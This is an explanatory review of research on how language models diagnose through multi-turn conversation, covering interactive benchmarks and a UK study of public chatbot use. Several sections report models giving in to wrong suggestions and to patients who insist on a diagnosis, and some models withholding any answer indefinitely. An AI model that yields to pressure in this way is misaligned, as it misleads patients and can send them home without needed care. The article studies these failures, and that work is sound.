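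Similar calculations can guide the choice of medical tests. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) uses Bayesian updates to select one test at a time, and reports better accuracy and calibration than its comparison methods on 114 simulated cases.

Some recent systems put the stopping rule in the prompt. In *ProbMedTOD* (2026), the model must ask between 5 and 60 questions and may not rephrase one it has already asked. It also gets hints from a Bayesian network, a graph of the probabilities linking diseases and symptoms. The minimum prevents the instant diagnoses that Chen and colleagues saw, but the questions could still be poor.

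The history-taking prompt in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) tells the model to stop once it has covered a list of topics or the patient can't answer. It also tells the model to treat "I don't know" as unknown and never as a no. In the headache example, a no to the question about onset lowers the probability of a haemorrhage from 1% to 0.1%. A system that recorded "I don't know" as a no would lower the probability tenfold without any evidence.

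### What models lose in conversation

Researchers can measure how much harder a conversation is than a vignette by hiding the vignette from the model and having a simulated patient answer the model's questions from it. Johri, Jeong and colleagues did this with 2,000 vignettes and four models in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, and called their framework CRAFT-MD. The strongest text model they tested was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still useful because it separates several possible causes of the drop in accuracy.

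| What GPT-4 received | Correct with four answer options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The opening complaint only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Without answer options to choose from, GPT-4 was roughly twice as accurate after asking its questions as it was with only the opening complaint, but still far less accurate than when it was given the full vignette.

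The summary contained only what the patient had said, rewritten as a single paragraph, so GPT-4 no longer had to piece together scattered replies. This recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points lost with answer options and 0.8 of the 22.2 points lost without them. Most of the loss therefore probably came from facts in the vignette that never came up in the conversation. Dermatologists who read a sample of the conversations about skin diseases judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of them.

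*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) added medical tests. The model being tested has 20 exchanges in which to question a simulated patient and request measurements, such as a blood pressure reading or an X-ray report, from a separate program. The paper came out in April 2026, but its models are from 2024 or earlier. On 215 cases adapted from the US licensing exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% correctly and GPT-4 51.6%.

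The limit on exchanges had a large effect on GPT-4's accuracy. It rose from 25% with 10 exchanges to 38% with 15 and 52% with 20, partly because GPT-4 often ran out of exchanges at the lower limits before giving any diagnosis. With 30 exchanges, accuracy fell to 43%. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that the longer conversations were harder to process, though with 215 cases some of that decline could be chance.

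Three physicians took the same test and averaged 54%, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their average is too uncertain to show that the model was better than doctors. Their reported margin is plus or minus 28.5 points. The models' margins are about the size of one standard error, and if the physicians' margin is too, a 95% interval would include almost every possible score. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn against generalising from three people.

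On average, GPT-4 obtained 67% of the relevant information, with 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. The nine-point gap suggests that missing information was only part of the problem. Which facts it missed presumably mattered more than how many, and a percentage doesn't capture that.

### Checking a drop of 13 to 39 points

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) also compared single prompts with conversations, but tested more models. They converted 1,387 exam and journal cases into records with 24 fields, such as the timing of symptoms, past illnesses and examination results. Fifteen models diagnosed each case twice, once from the full record in a single prompt and once by questioning a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Every model did worse in conversation, by 13 to 39 points.

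| | Full record | Conversation | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 13.4 |

Phi-4 had the smallest drop mainly because it started with the lowest score. Kimi-K2.5, from early 2026, performed best in both conditions, but none of the fifteen models is among the strongest now.

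A drop like this could simply be due to missing test results. The full records often contain blood tests, scans and examination findings, which patients generally can't report. In a sample of 300 records, about 80% had an entry in the examination fields. If the models had these findings in the single prompt but not in the conversation, the comparison would be weak evidence about the quality of their questions.

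Missing findings should explain little or none of the drop, because the model playing the doctor starts each conversation with a "chart blurb" that contains the examination field and any additional notes, including laboratory and scan results.

In one published failure, the patient was a 63-year-old smoker with fatigue, confusion and dangerously low blood sodium. The correct diagnosis was a hormone disorder that makes the body retain too much water. The model had the sodium result from the start because it was in the examination field, but it asked about the patient's symptoms and habits for 20 turns and never gave a diagnosis.

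The instructions may have contributed to failures like this. They tell the model to act as if it knows nothing about the case and to pretend to carry out the examinations in the blurb as it talks. A model that takes this literally could hold back findings it already has. A test like Johri and colleagues', with the blurb and the conversation rewritten as a single summary, would show how much the role-play matters.

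The scoring may matter even more, because an answer that names two possible diagnoses without choosing between them counts as wrong, even if one of them is right. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 failed conversations from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 40% of them the model hedged or spoke only generally about further tests, and in 30% it never asked the questions that reviewers considered decisive. It gave too broad a diagnosis in 13% and no usable diagnosis in 9%.

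Hedging made up 35% of GPT-4o's errors, or about 24 points of accuracy. If all those answers had included the right diagnosis and counted as correct, GPT-4o's 36-point drop would shrink by about two-thirds. The real effect is probably much smaller, because many of the hedged answers must have missed the diagnosis, and more lenient marking would also raise the single-prompt scores.

Hedging is sometimes right. In the headache example, migraine is still the most likely diagnosis, at 39%, after the person answers yes to the question about onset, but the best reply is that a haemorrhage is possible and they need a scan now. MedRoundsQA's marking would give credit for a confident "migraine" whenever that was correct and would never give credit for the safer reply.

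Gathering more information didn't reliably improve the diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained 30% of the available information and got 24.7% of the cases right, while Kimi-K2.5 obtained 14% and got 41.9% right. However, the figures for information obtained are questionable. HuatuoGPT's figure was 37%, but a separate analysis found that it had explicitly asked about only around 1% of the available items in each group of fields.

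In MedRoundsQA, accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, although the questions became more relevant with higher turn limits. GPT-4's accuracy in AgentClinic rose much more between 10 and 20 exchanges, probably because it had to use some of them to order tests, while MedRoundsQA included the test results in the prompt.

The comparison with doctors is stronger here than in AgentClinic. Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases and diagnosed 27, 29 and 31 correctly. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 19. The doctors also needed fewer turns, averaging 7.3 against 12.3 for the models. With only three doctors, the size of the gap is uncertain, but each of them beat every model. The comparison didn't include Kimi-K2.5, which might well have scored closer to the doctors.

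### Patients who describe the same illness differently

Mohamed and colleagues also varied how the simulated patients talked while keeping the medical record the same. The patients ranged across six levels of education, from a person who can't read to a health professional, and differed in their English, emotional state and occupation. Diagnostic accuracy was about 7 to 8 points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated. Limited English and a manual job also lowered accuracy, and emotional state had only a modest effect.

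In one example, two patients have heart failure. The less educated one talks about eating too much salt, and the model pursues stomach problems. The more educated one mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, which leads the model to ask about breathlessness when lying flat. That question points to the right diagnosis and would have been just as useful with the first patient. The model failed to make up for some of the difference in how the patients described their illness, as a good questioner should.

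But the personas differ in more than style. In the sample speech for the patient who can't read, the patient doesn't know exactly when the pain began, which could leave out a useful fact. The sample health professional suggests two possible diagnoses, although a separate instruction forbids patients to draw medical conclusions. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in the information patients provide. Real patients differ in these ways too, but how well simulated patients represent them is a separate problem.

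### Scoring the questions themselves

A model can reach the right diagnosis by luck after poor questions, or miss it after good ones. Chouayfati and colleagues therefore propose measures of the questioning for MTDiag, but haven't yet used them to compare models. Software links each question to a standard code for the symptom it asks about, so a program can check which symptoms the model covered.

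The first measure is a symptom elicitation score. Each symptom is weighted by how often it occurs in the correct disease, from 1.0 if it is always present to 0.1 if it is very rare. A model earns the weight by asking about the symptom. To count as reliable, it has to reach the right diagnosis and score above a minimum on elicitation. Giving a diagnosis with a score below that minimum counts as premature closure, and asking only about the symptoms of one wrong disease counts as anchoring.

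These weights are flawed because a common symptom of a disease isn't necessarily a useful one to ask about. If a disease always causes headache, asking about headache earns full weight, even when every other candidate disease also causes it. Weighting each symptom by how well it separates the correct disease from the other candidates could improve the score. A fixed minimum could also penalise a questioner who needs only one decisive answer.

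Chouayfati and colleagues assess harm separately. Their most serious tier is recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient's actual disease, followed by delaying care in an emergency and then leaving out critical advice. A system that scored the two headache questions by their consequences would need a similar ranking of harms.

*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency. It generates new cases from a database of diseases and symptoms, then counts the positive and negative findings a model obtains per turn and reports the share that are positive. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, diagnosed between 48.3% and 72.9% of the cases correctly. But a high share of positive findings isn't always good. In the headache example, 96% of people would answer no to the question about a sudden onset, so the question would look wasteful on this measure.

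A third approach compares the model's questions with what doctors did. In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 510 cases from published case reports and used 225 of them to test four models. They scored how closely each conversation followed the documented course of the case, and found trade-offs between covering the evidence, gathering it in the documented order and using few turns. The order in a case report isn't necessarily the best one, so a model that departs from it may still be asking good questions.

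### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models appear much better at reaching the diagnosis in an interactive test. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 333 tasks written by clinicians. Each model had a fixed number of turns to gather evidence, by questioning a virtual patient and requesting examinations, and to record a diagnosis. The best models' diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%.

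The same models passed fewer than 30% of the tasks. Each task has its own criteria for success, such as obtaining the relevant history, choosing examinations and following limits on what the model may do. A model can do fairly well on each criterion and still have a low pass rate. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model had to meet them all, meeting each one 88% of the time would give a pass rate of 28%. Doctors' scores on the same tasks would make the models' pass rate much easier to interpret.

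Given the 90.7% figure, we can't assume that current models lose 30 or 40 points in conversation, as GPT-4o did. The figure doesn't prove that the drop in MedRoundsQA has gone away, because the cases are different. A direct comparison would require the same new models to diagnose the same cases from a complete record. The remaining weakness seems to be more in how the models conduct the consultation than in the diagnosis they give.

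Information gain does not measure how well a model responds to what the patient wants to know, which is part of conducting a consultation. *TeleMedBench* (2026) has 996 simulated online consultations in which patients ask their own questions, correct earlier statements and share images. In one, a patient recovering from kidney cancer surgery asks whether postponing a scan could delay the discovery of a recurrence, then worries about radiation when the doctor proposes more frequent scans. Models are scored on whether they addressed the patient's concerns and whether their medical statements were accurate.

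## Revising a diagnosis as information arrives

Even a model that never has to ask a question must handle facts that arrive over several messages. Someone with a headache might mention only in a fourth message that the pain came on within seconds. Repeating advice that was reasonable after the first message could then be dangerous. Researchers can test this skill separately from history taking by giving every model the same facts about an unchanging illness, in the same order, regardless of its replies.

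### Cutting a case into pieces

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MINT, a multi-turn test with 1,035 cases from five existing question sets, 600 of them from MedQA. A language model split each case into pieces, gave each piece one of 13 labels, such as medication history or laboratory results, and rewrote it as a full sentence. A typical case takes nine turns.

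Splitting a case into pieces could lose information, so the researchers also rejoined the pieces and gave them to the models in one prompt. Average accuracy was within a point of that on the original text. Any larger drop in accuracy in conversation must therefore come from how the facts are presented.

MINT has two versions. In one, the model sees the question and the answer options before any facts about the patient, and its instructions tell it to wait until it has enough information. At each turn it can wait, answer, or change an earlier answer. In the other, the question comes last and the model answers once. These are the MedQA results for three models:

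| | Full case in one prompt | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in almost a quarter of cases, but by the last turn it was nearly as accurate as it had been with a single prompt. It went from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%, so it corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and changed about 2% of its right ones to wrong ones. The danger with a model like this is that someone acts on the first answer and leaves before the model corrects it.

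Med42-v2-70B, a model tuned for medicine, almost always answered before receiving any facts about the patient. It later corrected just over half of its wrong answers. Some small models did worse. Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected, so extra facts don't automatically improve a diagnosis.

When the question came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no final answer in 21.7% of the MedQA cases, seemingly because the instruction to wait made it hold off too long. The table's 93.2% accuracy figure must therefore cover only the cases it answered. If unanswered cases count as failures, its accuracy was about 73%. With the question last, it left only 2.0% unanswered and was right in about 89% of all cases.

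Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, a figure that appears to describe GPT-5-mini in conversations of 4 to 16 turns. Timing differed a lot between models. In nine-turn cases, the first answer came on average at turn 1.0 for Med42-v2-70B, 3.7 for GPT-5-mini and 6.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

MINT also makes revising a diagnosis easier for models, because the facts are true and mostly point towards the answer, as in most vignettes, and the answer options stay in view. In *ROUNDS*, a follow-up on the same cases, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the options. With all the facts delivered, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the MedQA cases fell from 94.4% to 75.0%.

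### The pull of a laboratory result

Some facts seem to prompt a model to answer. In ten-turn conversations with GPT-5-mini, Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to turn 2, 5 or 10. When the results came at turn 2, the model gave its first answer on that turn in 75.0% of cases. The figures for turns 5 and 10 were 13.9% and 8.3%.

The three percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, with 27, 5 and 3 immediate answers. Part of the difference is unavoidable because the model had often answered before turn 5 or 10. Still, 27 of 36 is a lot of answers at the second of ten turns.

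Giving GPT-5-mini laboratory results early changed when it answered but hardly changed how often it was right. Across the MedQA cases with laboratory findings, its first answers were correct 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping such results for later turns to avoid a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%, but that number matches a comparison of when the question was asked. With the results placed late, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.1% at its first answer when the question came first and 92.4% when the question came last. Because this gap comes from the timing of the question, it is not a reason for patients to delay sharing laboratory results.

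### Knowing when the evidence is enough

MINT doesn't mark the point at which an answer becomes justified. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to mark that point in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* They had three models read 1,050 published case reports and mark the earliest turn at which the facts ruled out all but one of ten candidate diagnoses. They kept only the cases on which all three models agreed, though people checked only some of the marks. The model being tested receives the facts one at a time, about 26 per case on average, and must either answer or wait after each one. Its answer is final, unlike in MINT.

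All nine models in the main test often answered at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases and the much newer Qwen3.8-27B in 36.6%. Turning on reasoning ("thinking") mode made their timing worse for all seven models tested with it, which then answered too early in 94% to nearly 100% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. Reasoning models had coped best when Bedi and colleagues altered exam options, but in that test they were given the whole case. When a model has only a few facts, longer reasoning may produce a more convincing argument for a guess.

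Lack of knowledge doesn't explain much of this. Among cases still open at the marked turn, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, but some still kept waiting. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in 11.3% of cases but never answered in 59.8%, so it got 34.2% of all cases right.

When Feng and colleagues shuffled the facts that came before the marked turn, the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Under Bayes' rule, the same facts lead to the same probabilities in any order. When a model waited until the marked turn in both orders, its probabilities were nearly the same, so the order had affected when it answered more than the probabilities it gave.

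### When an opinion counts as evidence

Patients also offer opinions, which a model must weigh when revising a diagnosis. Under Bayes' rule, an opinion carries some weight if people are more likely to hold it when it is true than when it is false.

In the invented headache example, after the person answered yes to the question about onset, the probabilities were 39% for migraine, 37% for tension headache and 24% for haemorrhage. Suppose the person then says "I think it's a migraine", and that 60% of people with migraine would say this, compared with 30% of people with either of the other conditions. The probability of migraine rises to 56% and that of haemorrhage falls to 17%. This update is correct, but the person still needs a scan because 17% is well above the example's threshold of about 2%.

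When a patient repeats a reassuring belief about their headache, the repetition should not change the estimated probability of a haemorrhage, since someone who holds that belief will repeat it whatever the cause. If a chatbot treated each repetition as fresh evidence, its estimate would fall to 1.8% by the fifth time, and the patient would go home without a scan even though the headache had not changed.

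### Sticking or switching

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models with a procedure they call "stick-or-switch". The model reads a case and chooses between the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong answer and asks whether it wants to stick or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out. No new facts arrive, and the model replies without explaining its reasoning. The score after T turns is

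C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₜ 1(the choice in case i at turn t is correct)

where the sum runs over the n cases and the product over turns 1 to T. One wrong choice therefore sets a case to zero for good, and small risks add up. A model that chose correctly 95% of the time at each turn would keep only 81% of its cases after four turns.

A model may also switch because it doesn't know the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the score with ordinary accuracy, when the model sees all the options at once. On MedQA the results included:

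| | All options at once | Correct through every suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4% | 41.0% |

The Qwen 3 result looks like a fault in the set-up. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions all scored about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the other two question sets. Tossing a coin at each turn would give similar scores if the MedQA questions had five options and took four turns (6.25%), and the others had four options and took three turns (12.5%). Without these three models, the average drop on MedQA shrinks from 16.4 points to 7.5.

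GPT-5.2, from late 2025, lost almost nothing on MedQA and 2.3 points on harder cases from a medical journal. It was less steady when every suggestion was wrong and it had to keep answering "none of the above", which it did through every turn in 69.5% of MedQA cases and 49.0% of the journal cases. Guo and colleagues report these as drops of 21.0 and 29.5 points, but they measure the drops from accuracy on the ordinary questions, so the true size is unclear.

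Guo and colleagues used a two-turn test to distinguish updating on correct information from yielding to any suggestion. Once a model had correctly chosen "none of the above", they offered it either the correct answer or another wrong one. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 accepted 93.1% of the correct suggestions and 4.2% of the wrong ones, so its response clearly depended on their content. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 91.8% of the correct suggestions but also 38.5% of the wrong ones. On the journal cases, GPT-4o accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. When a model accepts wrong suggestions this often, its switch to a right answer is weak evidence that it assessed the suggestion.

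### Patients who insist

A worried person might say something more forceful than "Consider this alternative option." In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had a simulated patient argue for a diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. They tested nine models without thinking mode on 1,391 cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants.

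The patient's belief could be a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease or a condition that doesn't exist. Eight of the nine models gave in less often as the belief became less plausible, as a model weighing the evidence should. When the belief was a close alternative, the models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, and Google's older Gemma-3-27B did in half of them.

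Counting only the cases in which a model adopts the patient's belief misses much of the damage. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, often to one that neither it nor the patient had proposed at the start. When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. These models seem to have treated objections as evidence against their diagnoses.

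Changing a diagnosis can correct a mistake, but on MedQA every model became less accurate under pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points when the patient argued for a close alternative. These losses were much larger than GPT-5.2's in the stick-or-switch test, probably because the patient argued back and the models had no list of options to return to.

The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had always dismissed. Models adopted this patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations. Doctors really have dismissed some people with rare diseases, so a model can't just ignore the claim. It could ask for a finding that would distinguish the patient's diagnosis from its own.

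### Advice from doctors and neighbours

The source of an opinion should affect its weight. In *ROUNDS*, Fang and colleagues gave seven models all the facts, recorded their diagnoses, and then presented a wrong diagnosis, attributing it to either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. GPT-5-mini abandoned a correct diagnosis in 15.4% of cases after hearing from the clinicians and in 1.9% after hearing from the neighbours. For Med42-v2-70B, the figures were 39.4% and 2.3%.

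The two messages also differed in wording. GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was about 14 points lower with the clinicians' advice, but the gap was 6.9 points when the messages differed only in how they described the source. The phrasing of the advice may therefore explain roughly half of the effect.

Some of these results are hard to call yielding, because trusting a doctor over a neighbour is usually sensible. In another test, the models read the votes of five clinicians. GPT-5-mini was right in 62.4% of cases when one of the five backed the correct diagnosis and in 90.0% when four did. A four-to-one majority of real doctors would be decent evidence, but these clinicians were fictional and had not examined a patient. The model already had all the facts, so a careful reply would include a question about what the clinicians had seen that the model had not.

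Medical training has mixed effects on how easily models are swayed. When patients in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment argued for a close alternative, MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for the general model it was built from. In *ROUNDS*, however, the clinicians' wrong advice generally reduced the accuracy of the four medical models more than that of the general ones. Training on medical text may make a model less likely to accept patients' claims and more likely to accept doctors', which could explain both results, but neither experiment tested this.

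### Recovering the lost accuracy

Models have a similar weakness outside medicine. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split instructions for tasks such as programming and maths into pieces and found that 15 models, all now old, did much worse when given the pieces one at a time. The models filled gaps with assumptions, offered full solutions too soon, and kept relying on those solutions when later messages contradicted them. A model's early guess stays in the conversation and can influence its later replies much as a fact would.

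The simplest remedy is to delay the answer. In MINT, accuracy was on average 20.1 points higher when the question came last than it was for the first answer when the question came first. Real patients tend to begin with their question, so a chatbot would have to hold back a diagnosis itself. Feng and colleagues blocked every answer until the turn marked as providing enough evidence. Among cases that a model had answered too early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points. This shows how much answering early reduces accuracy, but in clinical use the turn with enough evidence isn't marked for the chatbot.

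Telling a model to abstain when unsure reduces premature answers but leaves many in place. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on 250 MedQA questions with the correct option removed and abstention allowed. The models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time, and a prompt encouraging them to abstain when unsure cut this to 48%. On open-ended health questions, the prompt reduced inappropriate answers by only 4 to 8 points. Without the prompt, even the best model answered too readily on 73% of the questions that lacked necessary details but showed no obvious danger, a category that could easily include a patient's first message about a headache.

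Restating the case is another option. Laban and colleagues tried it with two models on four non-medical tasks:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one prompt | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Pieces over several turns, with all earlier ones repeated each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Pieces over several turns, with all of them repeated once at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

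Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, and repeating it at every turn recovered about a fifth. For GPT-4o-mini, these methods recovered 44% and 31%. Both leave the model's earlier guesses in the conversation, which may be why so much of the loss remains. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites evidence that leaving out all of the model's own messages recovers much of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering, and found that merging the conversation into one question closed the whole gap for some search methods.

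Feng and colleagues built a system that gives the model, at each turn, the full list of facts so far and notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. When the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model checks for missing information that could change it and must quote the facts that support it. A program checks that the quotations are real before the system gives the answer. Accuracy rose for all five models, including from 60.2% to 78.0% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 34.2% to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

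With the running record but not the disease notes or the second check, four of the five models scored about the same as the plain model or slightly below it, though on only 200 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 75.0%. Its main fault had been waiting endlessly, and the system showed it only its last two decisions, which may have stopped it from copying a long run of earlier ones. The other four tended to answer too early and needed the notes and the check.

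The full system also made all five models much less likely to reach the wrong diagnosis because of a misleading fact. Feng and colleagues didn't test it on a patient who keeps insisting.

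## What happens when members of the public use a chatbot

Nearly all the patients in the tests so far were scripts or language models, and none had to act on the answer. But in a 2026 KFF poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. To find out whether chatbots help with such decisions, researchers have to give people a chatbot and record what they decide.

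*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who used their usual sources, and about equally likely to choose the right level of care.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that start in everyday life, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best disposition: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. Their combined lists became the answer key for the diagnosis.

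Each scenario also includes irrelevant details, so participants have to pick out the relevant ones. In the haemorrhage scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and every group produced 600 responses.

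For each scenario, participants said which health service they needed and which specific conditions were relevant to that choice. The second answer counted as correct if any condition they named matched the doctors' list.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios with no participant involved. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%.

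| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions listed per participant response (95% interval) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, a drop of 26 points. Participants then listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a further drop of at least 34 points. So participants left out a chatbot's relevant suggestions about half the time or more. Command R+ users listed the fewest relevant conditions, although the model mentioned them most often.

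The 94.9% may overstate the models' performance. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a longer list had more chances of being right, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group was scored the same way and had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40%, and the odds ratio implies it was at most about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions.

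The four groups were about equally accurate on disposition. Overall, 43.0% of responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 6 percentage points either way. The trial therefore rules out a benefit of ten points or more from using a chatbot, but not one of three or four.

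Much of the error on disposition came from the models. A participant who passed on every detail and followed the model's advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong disposition in 44% of cases. The models could identify the conditions, however, and nearly all of the loss in accuracy on that task happened during the conversation or afterwards.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

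In a gallstones scenario, one participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pain that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that were in the written scenario and would have pointed to gallstones. A doctor would have asked about them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* explains that users often didn't know what information the model needed.

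The models also misinterpreted some messages. In two transcripts, a model focused almost entirely on a single term that wasn't central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more, it gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied further details. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some participants coped with such mistakes. For example, Llama 3 at first misunderstood the symptoms in a conversation about kidney stones, but the participant guided it to a correct conclusion.

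When a model did suggest a relevant condition, it usually suggested others too. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Someone picking at random from the model's suggestions would have done almost as well. This may be the hardest problem to fix, because people who could tell which suggestion fit their symptoms would have less need of a chatbot.

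Participants also differed in how they questioned the model and judged its advice. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back some symptoms and used them later to test the model's suggestions, which is a reasonable way to check a diagnosis but gives the model less information to base it on.

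Many people outside the trial also don't follow chatbot advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About half of the 63 had followed the advice, and about a fifth had checked it against another source. Both shares were lower than for information from search engines.

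### Two messages about the same headache

Two participants given the haemorrhage scenario wrote similar messages to GPT-4o and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a republished New York Times article, prints both exchanges.

One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, water and painkillers. Another participant also mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but called the headache the worst ever, wrote that it had come on suddenly, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call an ambulance because they might have meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

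Some difference between the replies is justified, because a sudden onset makes a haemorrhage much more likely. But the first participant never said how quickly the headache had come on, and GPT-4o gave advice that would be safe only if the onset had been gradual. The participant had already reported a stiff neck, so the obvious reply was to ask how quickly the headache had peaked. A stiff neck with sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, however fast the headache develops.

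Bean blames the difference on "very, very small words". That is plausible, but two conversations can't prove it, because a chatbot can give different replies to the same message. To separate the effect of wording from this variation, researchers have to change one phrase at a time and repeat each version.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether scores on medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the ten scenarios and compared each model's score on them with how well participants had done using that model. The exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely unrelated to them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

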